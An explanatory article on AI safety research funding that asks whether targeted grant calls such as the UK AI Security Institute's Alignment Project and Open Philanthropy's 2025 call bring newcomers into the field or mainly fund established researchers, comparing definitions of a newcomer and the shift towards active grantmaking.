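# Do AI safety funding calls draw newcomers or fund researchers already in the field?

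## Targeted safety calls and the ways of counting a newcomer

AI safety research is work on preventing serious harm from AI systems, including systems that pursue unintended goals. A central part of it is alignment research, on how to build systems that do what people intend and that people can oversee and correct. Other parts include interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained model) and control (limiting the damage a system could do even if it tried to cause harm). AI companies employ many of the people who do this work, and much of the rest happens in universities, nonprofits and new institutes that depend on grants. Funders award some of these grants through targeted calls, also commonly called requests for proposals (RFPs), which are public invitations to apply for money for work in research areas the funder has listed in advance.

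Funders often hope that a call will bring in people who have never worked on the subject. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), encouraged applications both from experts and from people who had "barely thought about" the listed topics. Later that year, the UK government's AI Security Institute appealed to researchers who "may have never considered this topic before". Finding out whether calls attract such people requires a definition of a newcomer, and several definitions are reasonable.

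### Who pays, and how much

Coefficient Giving, whose largest backer is the foundation Good Ventures, is by far the biggest outside funder. The AI Security Institute runs funding calls with public money and money from partners. Calls also come from Schmidt Sciences, a private science foundation, and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity concerned with how AI systems interact.

According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the foundation committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that $157 million went to technical safety research alone in 2025, through more than 200 grants. The UK Institute's main call, the Alignment Project, had £27 million. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba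 wrote that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, was finalising more than $130 million in grants. That sum also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people, with no separate figure for model safety.

AI companies help fund safety research done outside them. OpenAI put £5.6 million into the Alignment Project, which Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also back. Google DeepMind is one of five partners that jointly consider applications to *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call from the Cooperative AI Foundation.

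Calls also don't account for most of the money. Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million on its 2025 call. Three of the grants that Coefficient Giving reported in 2026 total almost $300 million: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation, more than $70 million for the lab Redwood Research, and $68 million to renew its support for the research group Epoch AI. The foundation also approved $10 million, 12 days after the first conversation, to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. That looks closer to active grantmaking, in which a funder picks a gap and recruits someone to fill it, than to a call. A count of who wins calls will therefore miss newcomers who enter the field in other ways.

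### How a call runs

The Alignment Project followed the usual sequence, and AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gives the planned dates. The Institute opened the call on 30 July 2025 and published a list of research priorities. Applicants had until 10 September to confirm that they were eligible and send an expression of interest, a short application that the funder uses to decide who may write a full one. They described the problem and their solution in at most 500 words, chose the listed priority that their project mostly addressed, and added a timetable and a brief budget. The Institute planned to reply on 17 September. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to write a full proposal, with help from a "Research Sponsor" assigned by the Institute. A panel separate from the sponsors judged the proposals, and each funder in the coalition could also score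 them by its own criteria. Decisions were due in November. The government announced the first 60 awards on 20 February 2026, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

Other funders use different application steps. Open Philanthropy asked for a first application of only 300 words, aimed to respond within two weeks, and accepted submissions on a rolling basis until 15 April 2025. For its 2026 call on trustworthy AI, Schmidt Sciences set a single proposal deadline of 17 May and promised decisions in the summer. A short first stage should help newcomers most, since they are the least sure whether a funder will want them and have the least material to reuse. But this is a guess about incentives, and established researchers can also write 300 words quickly.

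The choice of research areas already favours some applicants over others. Open Philanthropy listed 21 areas, marked eight as favourites and warned of a high bar for three. One of those three was conceptual research on the risks from powerful AI, probably the best fit for a philosopher. The foundation said its list leaned towards areas that its own evaluators knew.

The AI Security Institute wanted originality beyond "incremental improvements to existing work", but also a team with the expertise and track record to deliver. Applicants named up to five earlier outputs relevant to the proposed research. An economist could presumably have named economics papers, so this did not exclude newcomers, but it favoured people whose earlier work was already close to a listed priority. For its larger grants, of $1 million and up, Schmidt Sciences gives priority to projects that are a primary focus for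 the lead investigator. Someone who wants to try AI safety alongside an existing research programme would do better to apply for a smaller grant.

### Four overlapping groups

People arguing about calls tend to conflate four groups. A mainstream academic is a researcher with a university post who did not build their career in AI safety organisations. An outside-discipline researcher is someone whose training and main publications are outside computer science, for instance in economics or cognitive science. A newcomer, unless a funder or author defines the term differently, is a researcher who had neither a safety publication nor a safety grant before the call. A repeat grantee is a person or organisation that already had a safety grant, and it is necessary to specify who gave that grant, because someone who has received one elsewhere in the field may still be new to a particular funder.

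These groups overlap in practice. AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT among the winners. They are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems, which makes them both mainstream academics and outside-discipline researchers. Their job titles don't show whether they are also newcomers to AI safety.

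Surya Ganguli of Stanford won an award in the same round for work with Eva Silverstein on making AI training more predictable. He too is a professor, but Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists him among the recipients of grants that followed an earlier Open Philanthropy call. He is therefore both a mainstream academic and a repeat grantee, though the earlier money came from a different funder. It would be wrong to count him as new to AI safety because he is a Stanford professor.

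Readers can also mistake a newcomer for an established safety researcher. Suppose a physicist leaves a university job, reads about alignment for six months and applies alone. An award list would show this person as an independent researcher, a label that many readers associate with the established safety community, though they would be a newcomer by any definition. Such people can apply to the Cooperative AI Foundation's joint call if they find an eligible nonprofit to manage the award. New organisations are also hard to classify. Resolution had no grant history because it was new, but its leader, Geoffrey Irving, had worked on alignment for years.

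The result also depends on whether one counts people or projects. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* lists Ben Van Roy on two of the 60 projects, including one with Ramesh Johari that the statistician John Duchi leads. A count by project includes Van Roy twice and has to give one label to a team that may contain both a veteran and a newcomer.

### One award list, four newcomer shares

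The number of newcomers a call attracts can depend heavily on how "newcomer" is defined. Suppose a funder awards ten grants through a call, each to a different person. Three recipients come from outside computer science, and four have never published on AI safety. Five have never held a safety grant from any funder, and eight have never held one from this funder.

| What "newcomer" means | Grantees who qualify | Newcomer share |
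| --- | --- | --- |
| Comes from outside computer science | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Has never published on AI safety | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Has never held a safety grant | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Is new to this funder | 8 of 10 | 80% |

All four figures are correct, so a funder could announce that 80 per cent of its grantees were new and a critic could reply that only 30 per cent came from other fields.

The table omits the stricter definition, neither a safety publication nor a safety grant, because the share of grantees who meet it cannot be calculated from the four totals. If the four people who have never published on safety are all among the five who have never held a safety grant, the share is 40 per cent. If the two groups do not overlap, the share is zero. This could happen if the four without publications had each received a small grant to retrain, and the five without grants had all published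 on safety while drawing an ordinary university salary. Finding the true figure requires checking both criteria for each grantee.

The four measures also differ in how much work they take. A funder can check its own records for earlier grants in minutes. Of the three measures that look at a person's history, this one will usually give the highest share of newcomers, because everyone who has never held a safety grant is new to the funder. Department pages give a rough idea of discipline. Publications are harder to use because someone must decide what counts as a safety publication. Open Philanthropy's areas included jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its developers tried to prevent), methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, and several kinds of interpretability. Many machine learning researchers work on these topics without thinking of themselves as safety researchers,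 and they count as newcomers only if their earlier papers are not classed as safety work.

### What an award list leaves out

The public usually sees only a call's award list, which leaves out the unsuccessful applicants. Suppose that 100 people applied to the invented call, whose grantees included four who had never published on safety. If 80 of the applicants had no safety publications, 5 per cent of them succeeded (4 of 80), against 30 per cent of the published applicants (6 of 20). If only 20 had no safety publications, 20 per cent of them succeeded, against 7.5 per cent of everyone else. The award list is the same in both cases, but in the first the call attracted many new people and the funder rejected nearly all of them, while in the second few new people applied but they did well. A funder that wanted more newcomers would need to change its selection in the first case and its publicity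 in the second.

A list of grantees can leave out most of the applicants. The Alignment Project made 60 awards from more than 800 applications. A list also doesn't show earlier attempts. One entry in AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* concerns whether people who had been unsuccessful in two of the Institute's previous programmes could reuse their applications. Anyone who did so and won would look like a first-time grantee, despite having tried for perhaps a year.

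The funders are much better placed to count newcomers. On the AI Security Institute's form, every applicant gave a link to a career profile and a list of relevant earlier work, which is most of the information needed to sort the whole pool by experience. A second round would also have allowed a comparison over time. In February 2026 the institute said that applications for a second round would open that summer, but the programme's page, *The Alignment Project*, now lists the call as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

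### New people and new work

Even a perfect count of newcomers would not show how the money affected the research. Redirection happens when a grant changes what a researcher works on. For example, an economist who studies auctions might win a safety grant, drop a planned auction paper and spend two years on how to reward AI systems for honest reports. Under relabelling, only the description of the work changes. A lab that had already planned to test how well image classifiers work on distorted pictures might win a grant by describing the project as research on the reliability of advanced AI, then run the same tests.

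Additionality is the part of the funded work that would not have happened without the grant. If a lab plans five experiments and has the money for three, a grant that nominally pays for all five adds only two. In AI Security Institute's *Grants*, the UK Institute asks applicants to its Challenge Fund, a separate programme of grants up to £200,000, for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". Applicants have a reason to say that their research qualifies, and the Institute cannot observe what they would have done without the grant.

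Whether a grant adds work, whether it changes a researcher's direction and whether it goes to a newcomer are separate questions. A veteran safety researcher who uses a grant to hire two doctoral students may add a great deal of work without changing direction. A newcomer who had already decided to move into safety, and had a salary to do it on, raises the newcomer share even though the grant redirects nobody. Relabelled work can also be additional if the lab had a plan but no money. In that case, the tests on distorted pictures would not have happened without the grant, although the funder's list of areas had no influence on what the lab tested.

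## The case that calls bring new researchers in

Supporters of targeted calls think many capable researchers would move into AI safety if a funder showed them a problem that suited their skills and paid them to try it. Most people who have argued this publicly work for funders. They read applications and talk to applicants, so they are well placed to know who changed direction, but they also have programmes to promote.

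### Three invitations

OpenAI made the most explicit appeal to newcomers. In December 2023 it partnered with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, to offer $10 million in grants for research on keeping AI systems safe once they surpass human abilities. *Superalignment Fast Grants* required no earlier work on alignment, and OpenAI said it was "especially excited to bring new people into the field". It argued that new researchers could still contribute a great deal because alignment was a young field with many tractable problems. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research.

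In 2025, Open Philanthropy had a different reason for welcoming people who had "barely thought about" its topics. It had already seen many researchers switch into safety and produce useful work, though it didn't name them or say how many. It wrote separate reading instructions for newcomers, advising them to read its account of the risks before looking for an area that fitted their expertise. It also encouraged people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept the money, partly to find out how much demand there was. Its start-up grants for new academic labs were open to people still looking for a faculty job. That may be the best time to change a researcher's direction, because they haven't yet hired students to work on another subject.

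The AI Security Institute welcomed everyone to the Alignment Project, whether "deeply versed in these research areas or just beginning to explore them". At the launch in July 2025, Mark Greaves of Schmidt Sciences, one of the backers, gave the project two aims. The first was to speed up the work of leading alignment researchers, which could be done without funding any newcomers. The second was to "attract brilliant minds from other fields" (UK government, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, 2025).

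OpenAI's wording is the strongest of the three because it waives a requirement that applicants might have assumed. But none of the three funders announced separate funding for newcomers, who had to compete with established safety researchers for the same grants.

### How an outsider becomes an applicant

The Alignment Project's documents show how a call could recruit an outsider. An economist who studies contracts but has never read a paper on alignment would first have to find out which part of the subject, if any, needs an economist.

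The Institute tried to solve this by writing its priorities as questions for particular disciplines. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* has 11 parts, including computational complexity theory, economic theory and game theory, and cognitive science, as well as areas where safety researchers already work, such as interpretability and AI control. The project's organisers suggested that readers skip to their own field, and they deliberately chose areas they thought the safety community underrated. An economist can therefore start from familiar concepts and learn alignment vocabulary later.

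Many of the alignment questions concern scalable oversight, or using AI to help people supervise AI on tasks too complex for them to check directly. One version is debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges. Some fields got more help than others. The organisers acknowledged that the most detailed parts were mostly those their own teams or collaborators had worked on. An outsider whose field had only a short entry would have had to do more of the work of putting alignment questions into that field's terms alone.

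The second step is an easy first application. The AI Security Institute limited the statement of the problem to 500 words, accepted a rough estimate of the budget, and let applicants submit before their university had approved the project. An economist with a half-formed idea could probably apply after a few days' work.

If the idea made the shortlist, the economist would have up to four weeks with a research sponsor. Sponsors advised on scope, methods, risks and budget, and checked the proposal before the applicant submitted it. This is probably the most valuable part of the design for a newcomer. A good economist can write a sound economic model but may base it on a wrong idea of how developers train AI systems, and a sponsor can catch that in one conversation. According to the AI Security Institute, shortlisted teams in the first round also worked on their "theory of change", the argument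 for how the research would make AI safer. Outsiders are likely to find that argument harder to write than the research plan.

However, the sponsors offered help only after the largest cut, which eliminated roughly seven in eight applicants. The Institute gave those applicants no individual feedback. The sponsors also reviewed the first-stage applications, so at least the shortlist was chosen by the people who would work with the shortlisted applicants. But the economist still had to convince them in 500 words written without their help, and if rejected, would not have known whether the problem was the idea or the explanation.

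Successful applicants could also get computing power. Amazon Web Services offered the project up to £5 million in cloud credits for experiments that a typical university department couldn't afford. This matters little to a theorist who runs no experiments, but it could decide whether a cognitive scientist can test an idea on a large model.

The AI Security Institute's answers to applicants' questions suggest that it wanted people who were new to alignment but expert in something else. Asked whether career changers without much research experience could apply, it said it would judge each case, but that approval was less likely without evidence of "successfully delivering work in the field". This nearly rules out newcomers if "the field" means alignment, but it could also mean the applicant's own discipline, in which case a contract theorist with a good publication record would have the evidence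 required. The second reading fits the rest of the call better, because the Institute refused to pay for training on the grounds that it expected teams to have the necessary skills already.

Doctoral students couldn't lead an application unless the university employed them, but a grant could pay for students and postdoctoral researchers who worked on the project. Some newcomers may therefore be junior members of a team, and a count of lead researchers would miss them. In 2025, Open Philanthropy similarly referred individuals who wanted to build a career in the area to a separate programme for career development and transitions.

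The recommended length of a project was 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if the Institute itself was paying. A short grant makes it easier to switch fields, because an economist can try alignment without giving up economics. But it also makes it easy to go back when the money runs out.

### The October 2025 conference

The Institute also recruited in person. With the nonprofit FAR.AI, it organised an invitation-only Alignment Conference in London from 29 to 31 October 2025 and offered some travel support. Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's chief scientist before he co-founded Resolution, advertised it well outside the usual safety circles. In an August message, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) invited users of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. He wanted more experts in complexity theory, software verification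 and other areas of theory to work on safety, including people who had never done so. When one reader asked "Why complexity theory?", Irving could link to the research agenda instead of making the whole case in a chat message.

After the conference, Irving (2025) wrote on Bluesky that the goal had been to gather a mix of people "experienced in and new to alignment". Mixing them makes sense because experienced researchers may know of problems that newcomers have the techniques to work on. The public posts don't show how many attendees were new or what they did next.

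The conference also came too late to produce applicants for the first round, whose full proposals were due on 15 October. Anyone who left London with a new idea would have had to wait for the promised second round, which now looks doubtful, though the AI Security Institute expects to run other academic grant programmes. Some participants may have joined existing projects or found jobs instead, but in that case they were recruited by the conference rather than the call.

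### Irving's argument for new disciplines

In his keynote at the conference, Irving explained why the Institute wanted outsiders. Edmund Lau's write-up of the talk, *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, puts the total effort on alignment so far at a few thousand person-years, most of it spent on a handful of approaches. In a mature field, specialists have already tried most of the promising ideas, so an outsider is unlikely to find an important one they missed. Irving thinks the odds may be better in alignment because researchers have tried so few approaches.

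He also argued that a single idea can transform a field. Public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, rests on the insight that some mathematical operations are easy to perform but hard to reverse. If alignment is similar, a few good ideas from complexity theorists, economists, physicists or cognitive scientists could be worth more than a large increase in existing kinds of work.

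Complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, is the clearest example. One of its questions is how someone with little computing power can check the work of someone with far more. Supervising an AI system more capable than its supervisors looks like the same problem. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, Irving said that much of his work, including debate, applies this intuition to machine learning. Cognitive science is relevant because human judgement and its biases still affect training. Developers try to automate human feedback, but researchers still spot-check the data and the models' outputs.

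The talk also explains why the agenda is written as it is. According to Lau's report of it, alignment frustrates researchers from mature disciplines because its core concepts are fuzzy and they can't see how a given line of work would help. Scientists like well-posed problems, so alignment researchers should state their problems in the language of each discipline and say what each formal version leaves out. If Irving is right, money alone would attract few good outsiders, and a call with a carefully written agenda should do much better than a general offer of grants.

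This seems a fairly strong argument for trying new approaches. Irving also admits that one new idea probably won't be enough and that every bet may fail, in which case evidence that alignment is hard would still help governments decide what to do. But the argument is weaker as a case for calls, because an idea that changes a field doesn't have to come from an outsider. Complexity theorists themselves proved the PCP theorem, another of Irving's examples. The theorem shows that a checker can verify a suitably rewritten proof with high confidence by reading only a few symbols of it. Established safety researchers could also learn the relevant mathematics, or find a collaborator who knows it.

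Irving's own career supports one half of his case, that an outsider can bring ideas that matter. He trained in computational physics and decided around 2013 that machine learning was going to matter. He and a colleague spent a year on a failed start-up that tried to build autocorrect for computer code. In 2015 he joined Google Brain, Google's AI research group, to learn machine learning properly. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he owed much of his early thinking on safety to colleagues he met later at OpenAI. He therefore needed several years of salaried work among specialists, and a six-month grant with a monthly call to a sponsor provides much less time and contact than that.

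Irving has since changed his method. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he described the Institute's alignment work as a bet on field building and Resolution as "pivoting more to the machines", with heavy spending on automated research. He repeated that "not much has been tried" and said that Resolution hoped to hire very strong mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists. He thinks some of the missing pieces may be good definitions that need little advanced mathematics, which a newcomer might find in six months or a year. But he also expects superintelligence within about two to three years. On that timeline, a researcher who needs two years to become productive would contribute much less than one who can start now, so the case for recruiting newcomers depends on how quickly they can learn.

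### Grantmakers who ask for proposals

A grantmaker can also find a promising researcher and suggest a project. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Mendel (2025) wrote that grantmakers at the foundation "don't just evaluate proposals; we elicit them". Jake Mendel, who had then been on its technical AI safety team for about a year, spent most of his time trying to get better proposals. This included writing calls, pitching safety research to promising people and pushing applicants to be more ambitious. The team had tripled in size within a year and roughly tripled its grants, and Mendel thought the average dollar was doing as much good as before. If so, additional grantmakers could find or create more good projects.

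Mendel's main example is a grant to Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal. Gross had asked for $10,000 to pay for computing time for an experiment. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger, and after several conversations with both of them, he gave them $1 million to try to found something ambitious in formal software verification. This means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. They founded a company called Theorem, which was accepted by the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and later raised money at one of the highest valuations in its cohort. According to Mendel, both founders say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant.

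This is good evidence of additionality, since the grant was 100 times the original request and the recipients say it changed their plans. It is much weaker evidence that funders bring in newcomers, because Gross was already asking a safety funder to pay for an experiment, and Mendel doesn't say whether either founder had worked on safety before. The example may not involve a call either. Mendel wrote in November 2025 that the request had come about a year earlier, probably before Open Philanthropy opened its 2025 call, and a series of conversations changed the project. That looks more like active grantmaking, and Coefficient Giving has since moved away from calls.

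A comment under the post comes closer to supporting the claim that calls bring in newcomers. Another grantmaker at the foundation wrote that Mendel had funded dozens of projects, and that many of the people behind them "wouldn't have worked on AI safety otherwise". The same colleague thought that Mendel's contributions to the interpretability and theory sections of the call had brought in better proposals than the colleague could have attracted alone. This links the text of the call to the quality of the proposals, but not to how new the applicants were to the field.

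The colleague's claim deserves some weight, because grantmakers talk to applicants about their alternatives and someone who worked beside Mendel would have heard about many of these cases. But "many" of several dozen could mean 10 people or 40. The colleague was also supporting a post meant to recruit more grantmakers, and didn't separate people who answered the call from people Mendel had approached. The phrase "wouldn't have worked on AI safety otherwise" could also describe an existing safety researcher who had run out of money and was about to take a job elsewhere. The foundation could clear up much of this by asking each grantee what they had worked on before and what they would have done without the grant.

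One commenter in the same discussion, who gave no sign of working for a funder, reported using Open Philanthropy's technical call to get people who wanted to move into AI safety to think about which experiments they would like to run or learn to run. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that a call can influence people who never apply. Someone could read the list of areas, spend a year retraining and take a job at a safety lab, and the funder would have no record of them.

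## The case that calls mostly fund people already in the field

Sceptics accept that calls reach some outsiders, but they expect established safety researchers to win most of the money, because these researchers know what funders want and grantmakers can check them quickly. Much of the support for this view comes from funders' own rules and from how the largest funder used its money in 2026.

### Why insiders do better

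People who already work in AI safety have an advantage before anyone applies. They read the forums where funders announce calls, and many of them know a grantmaker. Some can skip the application form. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance recommended that past grantees contact their previous grant investigator directly. If former grantees get their next grant through a private conversation, newcomers will make up a larger share of the call's award list than of the funder's grants as a whole.

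People also move between funders and the organisations that funders support. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, pointed to names that recur among groups that test AI systems, arguing that such groups aren't independent enough of industry and donors. One example is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation group Guidelight and previously ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a funder. Someone who has worked at a funder will have a good idea of what it wants long before a call appears, though a few selected careers can't show that any grantmaker favoured a friend.

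Insiders also know the vocabulary. The governance call asked for "reasoning transparency", which means showing how you reached a conclusion and how sure you are of it. It also asked applicants to be "scope sensitive", which means caring more about larger problems. Both phrases are common in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has shaped much of safety funding. A political scientist might do both without having heard either phrase. Coefficient Giving said that familiarity with its general outlook on AI would probably improve an applicant's chances, though it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff.

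The rules on past results were less one-sided. For research projects, the foundation wanted a leader who had produced high-quality research, preferably working at or with an established institution. A law professor who had never written about AI could meet both conditions. The foundation was stricter about unrestricted support, which it reserved for organisations with successful work in directly relevant areas and plans to continue it. People with no research record could still apply with a promising, well-defined project. The foundation suggested that they name expert advisers, which is easier for someone who already knows the field.

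According to *What's wrong with grantmaking* (2026), an ordinary application requires one person to do three jobs: work out what the field lacks, design a project to supply it, and show that they can run it. People who have spent years in AI safety are usually best at the first. A targeted call does part of that job for applicants by listing research areas, but these can be very broad. One of the six areas in the governance call was developing government policy proposals in enough detail for policymakers to debate them. To choose a useful proposal, an applicant would have to know which ones others had already worked out.

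Then the grantmaker has to check the applicant. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong, argues on its funding platform Lightcone Commons that there are very few reliable signs of a good grant and that applicants can game most of them. If so, a reference from someone the grantmaker trusts is very useful. Lightcone finds evaluators through its existing network and those of participating funders.

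The research nonprofit FAR.AI went further and considered only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record. It says on its undated page *Grantmaking* that this was because it had limited capacity to evaluate people. It had $12 million from Open Philanthropy to distribute. The grants it lists went to researchers at Berkeley, Santa Barbara, Maryland and ETH Zurich, so a closed process can fund mainstream academics, though only those the nominating experts know. FAR.AI planned to open public calls later.

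### When a funder should prefer them

In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that there may be only 30 to 60 people in the world who make AI safety grants. Hazell expects them to soon direct more than $1 billion a year, an average of at least $17 million to $33 million each. 80,000 Hours warns in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that with so few grantmakers, much of the new money could take years to spend.

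Suppose a grantmaker has 20 working days left to check proposals, and an insider's proposal takes two days while an outsider's takes five. The grantmaker can fund ten insiders or four outsiders, so an outsider's project would have to be two and a half times as valuable to justify the extra time. A funder with no prejudice against newcomers could therefore fund very few of them.

The answer changes if insiders have other sources of money. If half of the ten would have found another funder, the grantmaker's 20 days add only five projects. An outsider with no alternative then needs to be only 1.25 times as valuable as an insider. Checking an outsider also makes the same person quicker to check next time. So the preference for insiders makes most sense for a funder that needs results soon and has few competitors.

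Small grants are also at a disadvantage because checking them takes nearly as much staff time as checking large ones. In its governance call, Coefficient Giving said it usually started a new grantee on $200,000 to $2 million a year, and it steered smaller requests towards other funders. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a "massive long tail" of small projects and independent researchers below large funders' thresholds or outside their pipelines. The post was promoting a database meant to fill that gap, so it had a reason to emphasize it, but a researcher new to safety would probably want to start with a small project.

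Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, could arrive within the next few years. It also argues that money organisations receive today is worth more than money they receive in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. Both are reasons to fund teams that can start spending at once.

It is also uncertain how long the money will last. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely AI companies were to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years, and suspected that several big safety donors were heavily exposed to such a crash. A funder who shared this worry might want to strengthen proven teams while it could, and might hesitate to draw academics away from secure subjects. One commenter, though, suggested that safety funding would matter less after a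 crash.

### Coefficient Giving's move to active grantmaking

Coefficient Giving closed its governance call on 25 January 2026, saying it wanted staff to spend more time finding and filling critical gaps themselves. By May, it had reported that it had received no good applications to fill many such gaps, and its grantmakers were looking for founders to start the missing projects. They wanted, for instance, a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialist auditors.

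The lack of good applications for these gaps suggests that a funder can't rely on publishing a list of problems to attract capable people. But it isn't evidence that insiders won the governance call, since they hadn't sent good applications for these gaps either. The call's rules may partly explain the shortage. Coefficient Giving had discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims, so some of the founders it later looked for had little reason to apply.

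The foundation's September 2026 update contains better evidence for sceptics. The Redwood Research grant covers two years. Epoch AI's grant covers three years and is more than double what the foundation gave it over the previous four. Grantmakers had encouraged both organisations to propose bigger plans. Jake Mendel was one of the two people who recommended the Redwood grant. The kind of encouragement that led to Theorem can evidently also work on an established lab, with far more money involved.

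These two and the Resolution grant together equal almost 30 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026, and more than seven times what it planned to spend on its 2025 technical call. The foundation doesn't present any of the three as a response to a call. It expects to keep turning down good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets.

This shows that established people receive a great deal of safety money, but not that they win most of the money in calls, because these grants seem to have been made outside calls. A sceptic could fairly answer that a researcher looking for support cares about the whole budget, and that calls are a small part of it.

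### Resolution and the missing second round

Resolution launched in June 2026 as Sequent, sometimes called Sequent Research, and later changed its name, so a tally of new safety organisations should count it once. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates the grant's announcement to the second week of July.

The founders were well known in the field. Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from the AI Security Institute's alignment team. Daniel Murfet and three colleagues came from Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses a mathematical theory of learning to study how AI models develop. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation of the grant. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and how much computing power the organisation needs.

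Resolution argues for concentrating researchers, and its argument applies quite directly to funding calls. It expects its lines of research to fill gaps in one another. For example, learning theory might show when in training to intervene, and work on human oversight might show what to change. If separate groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in a few years, they will have time for very few exchanges. A call such as the Alignment Project, which spread its money over 60 projects, has this problem unless someone brings the grantees together often.

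Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. It plans to hire experienced researchers and, for now, nobody who needs substantial mentoring. It acknowledged that it might worsen the shortage of people able to found organisations and unintentionally reduce opportunities for early-career researchers. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* reports that at least one existing group has already joined Resolution. Such moves may make people more productive, but they don't add anyone to the field.

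However, one of the insiders, Murfet, came from another field. He gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. Resolution is also inviting applications from theorists who agree that alignment is urgent, some of whom could come from other subjects, and it has a small budget for grants to other groups. If Resolution hires ten complexity theorists who have never worked on safety, Coefficient Giving's list of grantees will still show one grant to a team of veterans.

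The Alignment Project's second round, promised for summer 2026, now looks unlikely. By June, three members of the team that ran the first round were launching Resolution, and their departure may have left the AI Security Institute without enough people to run another. The Institute gives no reason on the programme's page, and a lack of money or a change of priorities could also be the cause.

Coefficient Giving committed more than four times as much to Resolution as the whole Alignment Project coalition gave to all its projects in the first round. That round came to about $36 million at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which gives the company's £5.6 million contribution as $7.5 million. Newcomers probably lose most from the missing round, because an established researcher can take a job at Resolution or write to a grantmaker, while an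 economist who first heard of the project in the spring had been waiting for applications to open.

### Calls for work in progress

Some calls make little attempt to change what people work on. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the AI company's service for training models further on new data. The credits were for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The company invited people already "working on a safety project" that more credits could speed up. It suggested several directions, including safeguards that survive later training, but left the list open.

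Credits pay for computing but not for anyone's time, so they are most useful to people who already have a salary and a project. A cognitive scientist who wanted to drop another study for six months couldn't live on them. The company openly aims to speed up existing safety work, and a project that can run twice as many experiments because of the credits does benefit. But a funder that counted the recipients as researchers it had brought into the field would usually be wrong.

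There may be exceptions. One suggested project is to find out when training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. A doctoral student in machine learning with a stipend and no safety publications could try this without requesting a salary, and $50,000 would cover many small experiments.

### Recruiting outsiders without a call

Supporters of recruitment can reply that calls are only one way to bring newcomers into the field. Their best example is the $10 million grant for the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman's institute. If the institute attracts other top mathematicians as planned, it could recruit more outsiders than many calls do.

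The case also weakens the argument that funders prefer insiders because they are easier to vet. A grantmaker can verify a Fields Medal in a minute, and it settles any doubt about mathematical ability, though it doesn't show that the winner will choose useful safety problems. Good mathematicians without a famous prize can't be vetted this way, so an open call or the institute itself is a more realistic way in for them. *What's wrong with grantmaking* makes a similar criticism of active grantmaking, that it only works if the funder already knows suitable people or has time to look for them.

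Funders are trying ways around this. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, accepts project ideas from people who don't intend to carry them out, pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes, and helps find someone to lead the work. An outsider can then lead a project that an insider proposed. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators recommend organisations that never applied, though the evaluators must already know of them.

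Coefficient Giving also still issues open invitations. With the September update, it launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start ambitious safety organisations. It is willing to give early funding to individuals and teams that haven't yet set up a legal entity, which removes one obstacle for newcomers. However, the foundation said it was thinking especially of staff at leading AI companies. An engineer from one of these companies might count as a newcomer, having no safety publications or grants, but would be much closer to the field than an economist or a cognitive scientist.

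The shortage of staff, which is an old problem, could instead explain the move away from calls. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Coefficient Giving when it was still called Open Philanthropy, wrote that a lack of grantmakers had held back its work for a year or two. In 2026, Coefficient Giving still named staff time as the main limit on its impact. It said it would have liked to keep the governance call open while recruiting founders, and that it would probably run more governance calls later.

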